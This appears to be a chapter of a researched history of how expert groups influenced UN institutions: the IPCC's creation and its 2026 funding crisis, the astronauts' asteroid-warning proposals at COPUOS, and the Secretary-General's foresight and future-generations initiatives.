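One reason was a finding about other greenhouse gases, such as methane and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The background report estimated that they would add about half as much warming as carbon dioxide. A rough calculation shows what this does to the timetable. Warming rises with the logarithm of the concentration, so each doubling of carbon dioxide adds the same amount. If other gases add half as much again, the total matches a full doubling once carbon dioxide alone has produced two-thirds of that warming:

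- 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59

When other greenhouse gases are included, carbon dioxide has to rise by only about 59%, instead of 100%, for the combined effect to equal that of a doubling. The 1983 meeting had expected carbon dioxide to be roughly 70% above its pre-industrial level by 2025. The background report thought carbon dioxide alone would not double until between 2050 and 2100, but the 1985 meeting included the other gases and concluded that the equivalent of a doubling could come as early as 2030. Jill Jäger, one of the participants, remembered people realising that it could happen in their lifetimes.

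But the finding wasn't new. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council had included the other gases and still advised caution. The audience at Villach was different. It included engineers, biologists and government scientists who had not worked on climate before and were surprised by the speed. Some of them were already getting practical questions. James Bruce, the Canadian official who chaired the meeting, recalled a provincial official from Alberta asking whether it was "throwing good money after bad" to keep rescuing farms from drought.

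Success on ozone also made a climate treaty seem possible. Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. Thomas Malone, who had chaired the cautious 1983 report, told the Villach meeting that he had changed his mind and that it was time to start framing a climate convention.

The sponsors had asked for this kind of advice. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, urged the scientists to recommend a coordinating committee and to discuss the options facing the world's leaders. UNEP's planning document for 1985 already called for a climate convention. The participants were independent of their governments, but a senior UN official was eager for them to reach roughly the conclusion they did.

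### Six advisers with no money

In July 1986 the three sponsors set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each nominated two experts. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) lists the group's faults: it had no budget, no defined range of subjects, and no duty to report even to its sponsors' governing bodies, let alone to governments. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and one of the six experts, said that it had "no money and no muscle".

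Another member, Gordon Goodman, who ran an environmental institute in Stockholm, raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in 1987, one at Villach in the autumn and one at Bellagio, Italy, in November. Goodman also advised the Brundtland Commission, and several people who knew the field credit him with drafting the climate passages in its report.

The organisers of the workshops wanted to give governments a numerical target. They based it on what nature could tolerate, chiefly how fast tree species can migrate as the climate shifts, and settled on warming of no more than 0.1 °C per decade. They concluded that meeting this target might require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by as much as two-thirds.

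Agrawala objects that ten years later there was still little scientific basis for a single threshold covering every ecosystem and society, and that deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgement that scientists have no special qualification to make. Stephen Schneider, an American climate scientist who favoured action, thought of early action as insurance, and he likewise told the US Senate in 1988 that whether to buy it was a matter of values.

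In 1986, during the Brundtland Commission's public hearings, Canada offered to host a conference on the atmosphere. It took place in Toronto in June 1988, with 341 participants from 46 countries, only 73 of them physical scientists. The participants called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions from 1988 levels by 2005. The energy working group had estimated that greater efficiency could supply half the cut and a change of energy sources the other half, though some participants remember campaigners pushing the 20% figure through. The target didn't come from the climate science, which had indicated a cut about three times as large.

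The conference coincided with a severe heat wave in the United States, and the organisers had to add press rooms. Governments did not meet the target. According to the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026), an online history of climate research, world emissions in 2005 were more than a third above their 1988 level.

### Why Washington wanted governments in charge

In June 1987 the WMO's Executive Council asked its secretary-general to set up "an intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change. By Agrawala's dates, this was three months before the 1987 workshops and a year before Toronto and the hot summer. That rules out the account, sometimes given by people involved in these meetings, that Bellagio led to Toronto and Toronto led to the IPCC.

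The process that led to the IPCC began after the 1985 Villach meeting, when Tolba wrote to George Shultz, the US secretary of state, urging the United States to act. An inter-agency board in Washington discussed the letter during 1986 but could not agree on an answer.

- The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because it was "not prepared by government officials". It also had a rival assessment of its own, which it had tried without much success to promote at Villach.
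- The White House considered the science inconclusive and feared expensive policies.
- The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a convention, but wanted governments to take part in settling the disputed science first.

An intergovernmental assessment gave the Energy Department official experts, the White House time, and the agencies that wanted a convention a process that might lead other governments towards one. The United States also distrusted Tolba, who had alienated some of its Latin American allies during the ozone negotiations, and it preferred that UNEP share control with the WMO. According to the American Institute of Physics, the administration also feared what the advisory group's independent scientists, who had links to environmentalists and private foundations, might say next.

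Other governments had their own reasons to agree. Limits on carbon dioxide would affect energy and farming everywhere, whereas ozone-damaging chemicals came from one industry. Most of the scientists at Villach were from rich countries, and many governments in poorer ones didn't trust an assessment that their own people had no part in. When Schneider doubted that another review was worth the trouble, Bolin asked him, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?"

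Agrawala also considers whether governments could have skipped the panel and negotiated a treaty straight after Villach. He thinks the science was at least as strong as the ozone science had been when governments adopted the Vienna Convention. But the ozone and acid rain negotiations had each been backed by a group of influential governments that already wanted a treaty, and he finds no such group for climate. If he is right, better science would not have brought a climate treaty any sooner.

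The IPCC first met in Geneva in November 1988, with delegates from about 30 countries, and elected Bolin as its chair. It divided the work among three groups. A British scientist led the group on the climate system, a Soviet scientist led the one on impacts, and a US State Department official led the one on responses.

### From the first report to the convention

Small states brought the issue to the General Assembly. The Maldives raised it in the Assembly's 1987 discussion of the Brundtland report. In October 1988 Malta introduced a draft resolution asking the new IPCC to review the science, the impacts and the possible responses, and to suggest elements for a future convention. The Assembly adopted a version that winter. For its first two years, the IPCC therefore both assessed the evidence and outlined a possible treaty.

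Delegates approved the IPCC's first report at Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990. A British diplomat recalled that the meeting ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates crowded round the podium shouting at one another. The report still clearly stated the science group's finding that, if emissions continued as usual, the world would probably warm faster over the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years.

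Tolba wanted a small expert group to prepare the treaty quietly, as one had for ozone. Brazil and Mexico objected because few developing countries had taken part in the first assessment, and because they saw climate as a development issue as much as a scientific one. They pressed the General Assembly to take over, and in 1990 it created a negotiating committee open to governments, which met five times from February 1991. Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. A framework convention sets general aims and procedures and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Governments promised to avoid dangerous climate change, but they accepted neither the Toronto target nor any binding limit on emissions.

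| Proposal | What governments adopted by 1992 |
|---|---|
| Periodic scientific assessment (Villach, 1985) | The IPCC, but under governments' control |
| Consideration of a global convention (Villach, 1985) | A framework convention |
| Warming of at most 0.1 °C per decade (Bellagio, 1987) | No numerical limit |
| A 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005 (Toronto, 1988) | No binding cut |

Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations, told Agrawala that the negotiators would "definitely not" have produced a convention without the IPCC. He thought that officials in many countries had learned from the panel because it was intergovernmental, and that this made them readier to negotiate. Agrawala treats Ripert as having no stake in the panel, which is a little generous, since Ripert had earlier chaired an IPCC committee and Agrawala himself had worked on its second assessment.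 But Ripert's view is plausible, because Bolin addressed every negotiating session and no other body was giving the delegates an agreed account of the science.

### How the IPCC works

The IPCC reviews published research in cycles of several years and does no research of its own. Governments take part at nearly every step.

1. Government delegates meet as the panel, agree the outline of a report and elect the scientists who will lead the work.
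2. Governments and international organizations nominate experts. The leaders of each working group choose authors from among them.
3. The authors write a draft, and outside experts comment on it.
4. The authors revise it, and both governments and experts comment on the new draft.
5. Delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. They accept the much longer report behind it without examining every sentence.

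IPCC reviews are far larger than a scientific journal's. In the first round for the 1995 report on impacts, each chapter had between 20 and 60 expert reviewers, about 700 people in all from 58 countries. But Agrawala found weaknesses. American industry lobbyists sent in identical comments as individuals, through organizations and as part of the US government's review, which made a minority view look more common than it was. Reviewers who agreed with a draft seldom said so, and authors had considerable freedom to ignore comments. In 1995 a chapter on the costs of climate change valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones, and that July the delegates refused to approve the working group's report.

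National interests show most during line-by-line approval. Small island states want stronger wording about risk, and oil producers want more about uncertainty. Developing countries want the summary to emphasise that rich countries caused most past emissions, while rich countries want it to emphasise that most future emissions will come from developing ones. Both statements can be true, so the delegates are arguing about which facts readers will notice.

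The American Institute of Physics history says that the IPCC's consensus rule was intended to be "a recipe for paralysis", and describes American lobbyists advising oil states on procedure at an early meeting. The evidence that the rule was designed to obstruct the panel is mixed. Governments approved the first summaries in 1990, but according to Agrawala, the written requirement for line-by-line approval dates only from 1993, after the treaty was signed, and the panel tightened its procedures mainly because critics were attacking its credibility. The rule didn't stop the IPCC from concluding in its 1995 summary that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on climate". The history attributes this to the delegates, most of whom are scientists or come from weather services, where someone who objects is expected to give a credible reason.

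The IPCC has 195 member countries, but only half regularly send anyone to meetings and about a quarter are active, according to Hughes in *Governments*. Hughes timed the speeches at a 2010 session in Busan, South Korea. The ten countries that spoke most often made 64% of all interventions, led by the United States with 50, Switzerland with 43 and Saudi Arabia with 33. Apart from Saudi Arabia, the only developing country to rank in the top ten by number of interventions or by speaking time was Brazil, which did so by speaking time. To argue over a sentence, delegates need staff who know the drafts in detail, and many governments can't spare them.

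### Experts in the lead, or governments in control

Some scholars see this history as a success for the experts. The political scientist Matthew Paterson attributed the rise of climate as an international issue to what Peter Haas called an epistemic community, or expert network, and thought the IPCC was that community "at its most organised". Good evidence supports his first claim. Ordinary people could not see global warming in 1985, and hardly any governments were asking for action. Tolba's letter followed from the 1985 Villach meeting, and the Brundtland Commission repeated the meeting's findings to a much larger readership. Bolin edited the meeting's background report, sat on the advisory group and then ran the IPCC.

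Haas himself, however, thinks governments created the IPCC to regain control over both the scientists and the diplomacy, because climate had risen up the agenda too fast for their comfort. The Energy Department's complaint and the White House's wish for delay fit this view well. So does the way the United States ran the working group on responses, reportedly using it to show that its domestic policies were working well and that nothing more was urgent. Haas thinks experts have most influence when they stay independent of governments, so he doubts that a body whose members are governments can work as an epistemic community.

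*Origin and Design* partly defends the arrangement. Because the negotiators had their own working group to argue in, the science group faced less political pressure at a time when it was vulnerable. Other scholars call the IPCC a "boundary organisation", meaning a body that scientists and officials run together and that has to satisfy both. They argue that government involvement makes the findings usable. Attendance gives this view some support, since the number of non-OECD countries at the panel's sessions rose from 14 in 1988 to 98 in 1995. Hughes finds the idea useful but thinks Haas's criticism still has force, because governments have tried harder to control the wording as the stakes have risen.

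The two sides are largely explaining different things. The panel is hard to explain except as a response to scientists who had warned governments, so the scientists deserve much of the credit for getting the issue taken up. They had far less say over what came next. Scientists at Villach had asked for a small task force, which governments replaced with a panel they controlled. The International Science Council's account of the period, which comes from the scientists' side, says only that "policy-makers" decided to replace the advisory group and leaves out the argument in Washington.

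Climate might have reached the UN anyway. Tolba already wanted a convention before the scientists met, the ozone treaty had shown how to make one, and the heat wave in the summer of 1988 would have frightened people even without Villach. But a negotiation prompted by the heat wave would probably have lacked an agreed account of the evidence, and the United States had already shown that it would use any disagreement about the science as a reason to wait.

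### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the climate convention (Lee, Amiri and Webber, Associated Press, 2026). The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defines withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the US exit.

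The United States had in practice stopped taking part a year earlier. It sent nobody to the panel's February 2025 meeting in Hangzhou, China, and ten American staff who supported the working group on cutting emissions could no longer do any IPCC work. The Japan Times (2025) reported that about 18% of IPCC authors had been American, more than twice the share from Britain, the next largest contributor.

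The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, and the United States has provided around 30% of them since 1988, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*. When the first Trump administration cut its payments in 2017, other countries gave more, but they have not made up the loss this time. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the American contribution at an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden and nothing since, and warns that the panel could run out of money by 2028. Its whole operating budget is about $9 million a year, a tiny sum for governments, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. PINA, a Pacific news service, reported that the IPCC's representative told climate negotiators in Bonn that the panel had received only 19% of its approved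 2026 budget by the middle of the year.

A separate dispute is holding up the next set of reports. Many governments want all three main volumes ready for the 2028 "global stocktake", a formal review of progress under the 2015 Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions to come out later. In October 2026 delegates met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They also failed to agree on a budget, and Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the talks and called the meeting a "profound disappointment". Skea had said that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments settled the timetable by the end of 2026.

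This deadlock began in 2024, when the United States was still funding the panel and attending its meetings, so the American withdrawal doesn't explain it. Delays also caused trouble in 1994, when the chairman of the climate negotiations complained that the convention was already under way and needed scientific input, and the IPCC answered that it had its own programme of work. The panel then produced shorter special reports on questions the negotiators had asked. Speeding up a main report is harder because it needs consensus, which a few governments can block.

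In November, scientists working on the new reports published an open letter about the funding and the timetable. Berwyn (2026) reported on the letter in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, just before the annual climate talks. After those talks failed, Trump said on social media that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" its earlier science. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'*, found that the group had done none of these things. Trump was most likely distorting new emissions scenarios that other scientists had proposed.

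## Working through a UN committee: astronauts and the asteroid threat

Astronauts who wanted a plan for dealing with dangerous asteroids had an easier start than climate scientists, who had no permanent body to report to until governments created the IPCC. The UN already had the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), a standing committee of governments that reports to the General Assembly. When the astronauts brought it a proposal in 2008, one of its teams had been working on asteroids for seven years.

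This route begins with observer status, which lets an outside organization attend a committee's meetings, speak and submit papers, but not vote. The observer writes a complete technical proposal on a subject the committee already handles, so nobody has to find a sponsor for a new agenda item or argue about which part of the UN is responsible. Experts and government delegates revise the proposal and send it up through the committee's yearly procedure. But the delegates can rewrite it, and because COPUOS decides by consensus, one government can block any part of it.

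The astronauts proposed three bodies, two of which exist today. The third would have advised the Security Council on whether to launch a mission.

### A subject the committee already had

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to the Earth's. In 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter, and the next year the UN held a conference in New York on the danger to Earth, according to *Near-Earth Objects and Planetary Defence* (2023), a brochure from the UN's space office, UNOOSA. A larger UN conference on space in Vienna in 1999 asked countries to coordinate their searches for these objects and to consider a common strategy. To follow this up, the UN's space committee, COPUOS, set up Action Team 14 in 2001. The team of government and non-government experts was to review existing work, find gaps and propose better coordination.

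The United States was doing most of that work. In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km wide within ten years, and in 2005 it extended the target to objects at least 140 metres wide, with a deadline of 2020. Observatories around the world sent their measurements to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, the international clearing house since 1978. But governments had not worked out what they would do if those measurements showed an asteroid heading for a city.

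### What the astronauts proposed

The Association of Space Explorers is a professional body for people who have been to space, and by 2008 it had members from 34 countries. At its 2005 congress, after the Indian Ocean tsunami, Hurricane Katrina and an earthquake in Pakistan, it published an open letter asking world leaders to take responsibility for preventing asteroid impacts. It then used its observer status at COPUOS to join Action Team 14, and set up a panel of experts in science, law, diplomacy and disaster management. The panel held four workshops, starting in Strasbourg in May 2007, and the association published the result in September 2008 as *Asteroid Threats: A Call for Global Response*.

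Russell Schweickart, the former Apollo astronaut who chaired the association's asteroid committee, set out the reasoning in a paper for space lawyers, *Decision Program on Asteroid Threat Mitigation* (Schweickart, 2008). He argued that new telescopes would soon turn a statistical risk into a list of particular threats. Astronomers were then tracking about 5,600 near-Earth objects. He expected more than 500,000 within 15 years, about 3% of them with some small chance of hitting Earth in the next century, and dozens worrying enough to need a decision. His forecast of 500,000 was far too high. In March 2023 UNOOSA's count was only about 31,000, partly because one of the big telescopes he was relying on had still not started work.

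His argument about when to decide doesn't depend on that number. A spacecraft can deflect an asteroid by hitting it, which slightly changes its speed so that it crosses the Earth's orbit earlier or later. The Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes, so a delay of that length is enough. A push ten years before the impact can be roughly a tenth as strong as a push one year before, because the delay has ten times as long to build up. Allowing for the time to build and launch the spacecraft, Schweickart concluded that governments would have to decide 10 to 15 years before the impact.

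That far ahead, astronomers usually can't say whether the asteroid would hit, or where. They can only draw a risk corridor, a narrow strip of the globe that may cross many countries. Deflection slides the point of impact along this strip until it leaves the planet. If the mission falls short, the asteroid lands somewhere else on the strip. Suppose an asteroid is heading for West Africa and a mission tries to push the impact point eastwards off the Earth, but achieves only half the push needed. The asteroid might now hit India, whose people would have been safe if nobody had done anything.

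Schweickart therefore wanted governments to agree on rules before a particular asteroid gave each of them something to gain or lose. The astronauts proposed three bodies:

- **An information, analysis and warning network** would run a global system of telescopes and set the criteria for issuing warnings.
- **A mission planning and operations group** of spacefaring countries would work out options for deflection and prepare a campaign if a warning came.
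- **A mission authorization and oversight group** of governments would decide how large a risk justified action, and would send recommendations to the Security Council.

### What governments kept

The association's panel presented its report to Action Team 14 on 30 September 2008. In February 2009 the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee of COPUOS agreed on a plan of work for drafting international procedures. It also heard a review from a committee of asteroid specialists at the International Astronautical Federation. Harris (2009), in *Assessment of the Proposal Asteroid Threats*, reported that the specialists strongly supported the general idea, including a UN body to set policy. But they asked who would pay for the observatories long-term, and how a UN body could "operate" a search that national organizations were already running. They also warned that alarms would be so rare that the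 new bodies would need other work in the years between.

Workshops followed over the next few years in Mexico City, Darmstadt, Pasadena and Boulder. The Association of Space Explorers helped organize several of them, often with the Secure World Foundation, an American space policy foundation. The proposal changed at each stage of drafting.

| Function | Astronauts, 2008 | Action Team, December 2011 | Action Team, December 2012 | Governments, February 2013 |
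|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Network that runs telescopes | Network linking existing institutions | Same | Same |
| Planning missions | Planning and operations group | Similar group, set up by space agencies | Advisory group | Advisory group |
| Authorizing action | Oversight group reporting to the Security Council | "International entity", with talks on the Security Council's role | COPUOS assesses the threat; countries able to deflect it set the thresholds | Nothing |
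| Disaster planning | A task for the network | Mostly a task for the network | A separate advisory group | A task for the network |
| Money | Funding policy for the Security Council to adopt | No cost to the UN budget | No cost to the UN | No cost to the UN's regular budget |

The Action Team dropped the proposal for an oversight group during 2012. In its December 2011 draft, UN COPUOS's *Near-Earth objects, 2011-2012* (2011), the team still asked the UN to approve the group, and wanted talks on the roles of the Security Council and the General Assembly to begin as soon as possible. The final recommendations a year later, UN COPUOS's *Objets géocroiseurs, 2011-2012* (2012), contained neither request, and the team gave no reason for the change.

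Under the replacement text, COPUOS would assess a threat and invite spacefaring countries to draw up plans, and a consortium of countries capable of deflecting the asteroid would decide the criteria for acting. This suggests that the space powers did not want to ask the rest of the world for permission. The permanent members of the Security Council also had little reason to let a space committee discuss their role. An oversight body would have needed staff and money, and the team had already promised that its plan would cost the UN nothing. These reasons are inferred, but they fit a committee in which any member could block the whole package.

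Governments then cut the text again. Their working group on near-Earth objects met in Vienna from 15 to 22 February 2013 and, as UN COPUOS recorded in the Subcommittee's report, recommended only the warning network and the planning group. It left out the procedure for responding to an actual threat and turned down the separate group on disaster planning, though it allowed for more advisory groups "if necessary". The full committee endorsed the recommendations in June, and on 11 December 2013 the General Assembly welcomed them "with satisfaction" in one paragraph of resolution 68/75, its yearly resolution on space.

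Action Team 14's chair, Sergio Camacho of Mexico, treated the question of authority as open. In a talk the next month, *Introduction to IAWN and UNCOPUOS* (Camacho, 2014), he showed a diagram of who would do what in a real emergency under the heading "Still to be further determined".

Some campaigners overstated the result. In October 2013, after an Assembly committee had approved the draft resolution, Luu (2013) wrote in *Astronauts and cosmonauts call for global cooperation on asteroid threat* that the UN had approved a role for COPUOS to "consider and authorize" deflection campaigns. The governments had not agreed to this. The post appeared on the website of the B612 Foundation, an asteroid-defence group that Schweickart had helped to found.

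Even so, the astronauts' influence is easier to document than the Club of Rome's. Their report appeared five years before governments acted, and the Action Team cited it, used its three functions as headings, and based its planning group on the astronauts' version. Some kind of warning network would probably have formed without them, since its parts already existed, the 1999 conference had asked for coordination, and the International Astronomical Union called for an early warning system in August 2012. The astronauts probably mattered more to the planning group, because without them the space agencies had no obvious reason to start meeting on the subject when they did.

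### The Chelyabinsk meteor

On 15 February 2013, the day the working group first met, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded in the air near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. According to Secure World Foundation's *Near-Earth Objects* (2014), the explosion released as much energy as about 500 kilotons of TNT, injured some 1,600 people and damaged more than 4,000 buildings. Nobody had detected the asteroid beforehand. By coincidence, a different asteroid passed 27,700 km from the Earth that day, as astronomers had predicted.

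The UN's plan was already in motion before the meteor, although news reports have since credited the meteor with starting it. The Action Team had finished its report and recommendations by 21 December 2012, eight weeks before the meteor, and COPUOS had decided in 2011 that the Subcommittee would consider them at this session. The meteor's timing still makes it look like a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that moves an issue up the agenda, as people would later say of the AI incidents of 2026.

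The meteor did not strengthen the plan either. Three days after it, Camacho presented the full recommendations to the Subcommittee, including the disaster-planning group, which would have prepared evacuations and emergency responses for impacts with little or no warning, like the one that had just occurred. The governments rejected the group within the week.

The meteor may still have helped in ways that are hard to document, for instance by making a delegate who disliked the plan reluctant to say so. It certainly brought press attention when the resolution reached the Assembly that autumn. But the Assembly normally adopts the committee's recommendations without a vote, so the resolution would very likely have passed anyway.

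### The first real alarm

The International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group started work in 2014. Observatories and institutes join the network by signing a letter of intent. The planning group is made up of space agencies and had 19 members in early 2025. The UN's space office is its secretariat. Both bodies report to the Subcommittee every year. The network issues a warning when the chance of an impact passes 1%. The planning group starts studying missions if the object is also wider than about 50 metres and could hit within 50 years.

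No asteroid reached these thresholds for a decade. Then, on 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4. In *Protecting Earth from the asteroid impact hazard*, Romana Kofler, who works with both bodies at the UN's space office, describes what followed.

| Date | Chance of impact on 22 December 2032 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | The network notifies the UN's space office, which informs all member states |
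| Early February | 1.9% | The planning group meets and decides to wait |
| Mid-February | 3.1% | Observations continue |
| 24 February | 0.004% | The network closes the alert |

When an asteroid is going to miss the Earth, the estimated chance of impact normally rises and then collapses. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere on a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. More observations shorten the line to 420,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance is now 3.1%, though the asteroid's course hasn't changed. A few more observations shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to almost nothing. Real calculations don't treat every point as equally likely, but the pattern is the same.

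Astronomers thought 2024 YR4 was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city. The risk corridor ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. The planning group was well prepared because its members had been meeting every week since August 2024 for an exercise with an imaginary asteroid (SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*). The group's chair told the Subcommittee that it was "premature" to recommend missions, and that the group would reconsider by early May (SMPAG (2025)).

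The warning system worked. Three centres, one American and two European, calculated the odds independently, every government received the same notice, and the alarm ended within four weeks. Waiting was also right, given how these probabilities usually change.

The alarm ended before governments had to decide what to do, though. The asteroid would fade from view in April 2025 and not be visible again until 2028. If the chance had still been 3% in April, governments would have had to either start building a spacecraft for an asteroid that would probably miss, or wait until 2028, less than five years before the possible impact. Schweickart had wanted 10 to 15 years. The planning group could have given governments options, but it only advises, and it decides by consensus. The Outer Space Institute, a Canadian research network that has mapped out such decisions, warns that international cooperation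 "should not be assumed".

### Why agreement was easy

No industry stood to lose anything, because governments did not have to ask anyone to stop selling a product, whereas they did with ozone-depleting chemicals and would have to with coal and oil. The costs were small, and most of the money had already been spent, because governments agreed to connect existing observatories. The UN's regular budget paid nothing. But the network relies heavily on NASA, which has funded most of the search telescopes and the Minor Planet Center, so, like the IPCC, it is vulnerable to changes in one country's budget.

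The hazard is also unusually easy to calculate. Orbits follow from known physics, any competent centre can check another's result, and new observations settle most disputes within weeks. Governments could therefore agree on a number in advance. A 1% threshold means the same thing to every government, whereas IPCC delegates can spend a night negotiating a single word.

The claim that no rival powers were involved needs qualifying. Secure World Foundation got involved partly because it feared that if one country announced an asteroid threat on its own, others would suspect its motives. It pointed out that Chelyabinsk was once a centre of Soviet nuclear weapons production, and asked readers to imagine the meteor exploding there at the height of the Cold War. Rivalry was a reason to share data, because every country gains from knowing that a flash in the sky was a meteor.

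Deflecting an asteroid raises different problems from sharing data about one. Schweickart estimated that about 98% of the threat could be handled without nuclear weapons, but the planning group still studies a nuclear explosion as an option. A country with a large space programme can also act alone, as NASA showed in 2022 when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes. A mission costs far more than a shared database and can move the danger from one country to another. Governments disagree about climate under these same conditions. In the astronauts' plan, the oversight group would have had to deal with them.

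## Proposals taken up by the Secretary-General: foresight and future generations

People who want governments to consider future generations have never had a standing UN committee to work through, as the astronauts did, and they have made the most progress by persuading the UN's own leadership. When the Secretary-General adopts an outside group's idea, the group gains a sponsor who represents no country and can set up small units in his own office.

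Governments usually begin by asking the Secretary-General for a report. His staff collect ideas from inside and outside the UN, and he publishes the ones he favors as his own proposals. He can then carry out those he has the authority and money for, while governments negotiate over the rest. The people or organizations behind an idea often go uncredited, which makes their influence hard to trace.

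António Guterres, Secretary-General since 2017, used this route in 2021 to put forward proposals on foresight and future generations. He has since carried out the two his own office could manage. Governments agreed to a summit and a declaration, which cost them little, but have not funded the envoy that campaigners wanted most.

### From a guardian to an envoy

In 1992, while governments were preparing the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, Malta suggested appointing a guardian to speak for future generations, but none was appointed. In 1997 UNESCO's member states adopted a declaration on what present generations owe to future ones, but it created no office.

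Campaigners tried again at Rio+20, the UN conference that marked the Earth Summit's twentieth anniversary in 2012. The World Future Council, a foundation in Hamburg, lobbied for ombudspersons for future generations, independent officials who would examine policies on behalf of people who cannot vote. The opening draft would only have committed governments to "further consider" an ombudsperson or a high commissioner. Negotiators deleted even this, and the final text invited the Secretary-General to write a report.

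That report, *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013), set out several options, including a high commissioner and a special envoy. Governments chose none of them. National experience with such offices was mixed. Israel had let its commissioner for future generations lapse after one term, and in 2012 Hungary merged its commissioner's office into a general ombudsman's office. Wales created a commissioner by law in 2015.

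### Who contributed to "Our Common Agenda"

In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments marked the UN's 75th anniversary by pledging to strengthen global governance for present and future generations. According to the United Nations' *Common Agenda Report*, they also asked the Secretary-General for recommendations. Guterres responded in September 2021 with "Our Common Agenda", in which he proposed a Summit of the Future, a Futures Lab, a Declaration on Future Generations, a special envoy, a regular report on global risks and a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a UN body with no remaining work.

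Guterres's staff published a list of sources, *Acknowledgments and selected references*. On future generations, they named the 2013 report, a 2016 paper by the Mary Robinson Foundation arguing for guardians, a 2019 paper by a network of national institutions for future generations, and *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. The UN Foundation, an American charity that supports the UN, had sent in a paper whose subtitle called for an agenda to "understand, act for, and represent" future generations. Guterres's proposals fit those verbs closely. The lab and the risk report would help governments understand the future, the declaration would commit them to act, and the envoy would represent people not yet born.

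The list does not include the Millennium Project, the World Futures Studies Federation, the World Future Council or the Club of Rome. It is explicitly not exhaustive, so a missing name is only weak evidence that an organization had no influence. The World Future Council has a reasonable claim to indirect influence. Its campaign was one of the pressures behind the 2012 draft. Governments replaced the draft's ombudsperson with a request for a report, and Guterres's staff drew on that report. The Club of Rome has a more distant link through the Brundtland report, which is on the list.

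The UN also had its own foresight staff. A committee of senior officials from across the UN's agencies ran a foresight network, which began the year before "Our Common Agenda", according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Foresight Network (2020-2023)*. The board reports that the network contributed to the committee's work on "duties to the future". UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's innovation lab, began its own foresight project in 2020. These officials could easily have come up with the idea for the Futures Lab. Documents trace the envoy back to the campaigners for future generations, but no comparable document shows an outside foresight organization proposing the lab first.

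### The futurists' own claims

*Five UN Foresight Elements of Our Common Agenda* (2022), the Millennium Project's report to the Secretary-General's office, covers five proposals from "Our Common Agenda": the lab, the summit, the risk report, the envoy and the reformed Trusteeship Council. It leaves out the declaration, the only text on future generations that governments later adopted. Between 9 May and 1 July 2022, the Millennium Project asked 189 people from 54 countries how much each of the five would improve global foresight and what would make it succeed.

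The organisers used a Real-Time Delphi, an online Delphi survey without separate rounds, in which participants can see the group's answers so far and revise their own. More than half the panel rated the Futures Lab the most critical element, and nearly 40% called the risk reports very critical. Participants thought a reformed Trusteeship Council would be worth the trouble of amending the UN Charter. Some had doubts about the whole package. One feared that the lab would become "another echo chamber", and another that it would recycle ideas about incremental change.

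The Millennium Project concluded that the international foresight community "overwhelmingly endorses" the five elements, but its survey is weak evidence for that. The Project recruited the panel through its own local groups and two associations of futurists, so people who work in foresight were judging whether the UN should do more of it. The panel included Jerome Glenn, the Project's chief executive, and about 20 people from Chile, more than from any other country. Of the 1,463 answers, 983 were comments. If the other 480 were the ratings, each element received about 96, from roughly half the panel.

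The survey also began eight months after Guterres published his proposals, so it could have endorsed or refined them but not originated them. It didn't visibly refine them. Participants wanted the lab to have funding for several years, the summit to meet regularly and a new UN office to study threats to human survival, an idea the Project had already promoted. None of this has happened. They also said that a risk report every five years would be too slow. The UN has since planned a much shorter interval, but the World Economic Forum was already publishing a risk report every year.

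In August 2022 The Millennium Project tried to turn the survey into pressure on governments by asking its readers to contact their foreign ministers and urge them to support the five elements in that autumn's speeches to the General Assembly. Glenn said that carrying them out along the lines of the study "could be the greatest advance for futures research and foresight in history". If a minister mentioned the lab after receiving such a letter, that would be some evidence of influence, though most of the elements needed money or legal changes more than mentions in speeches.

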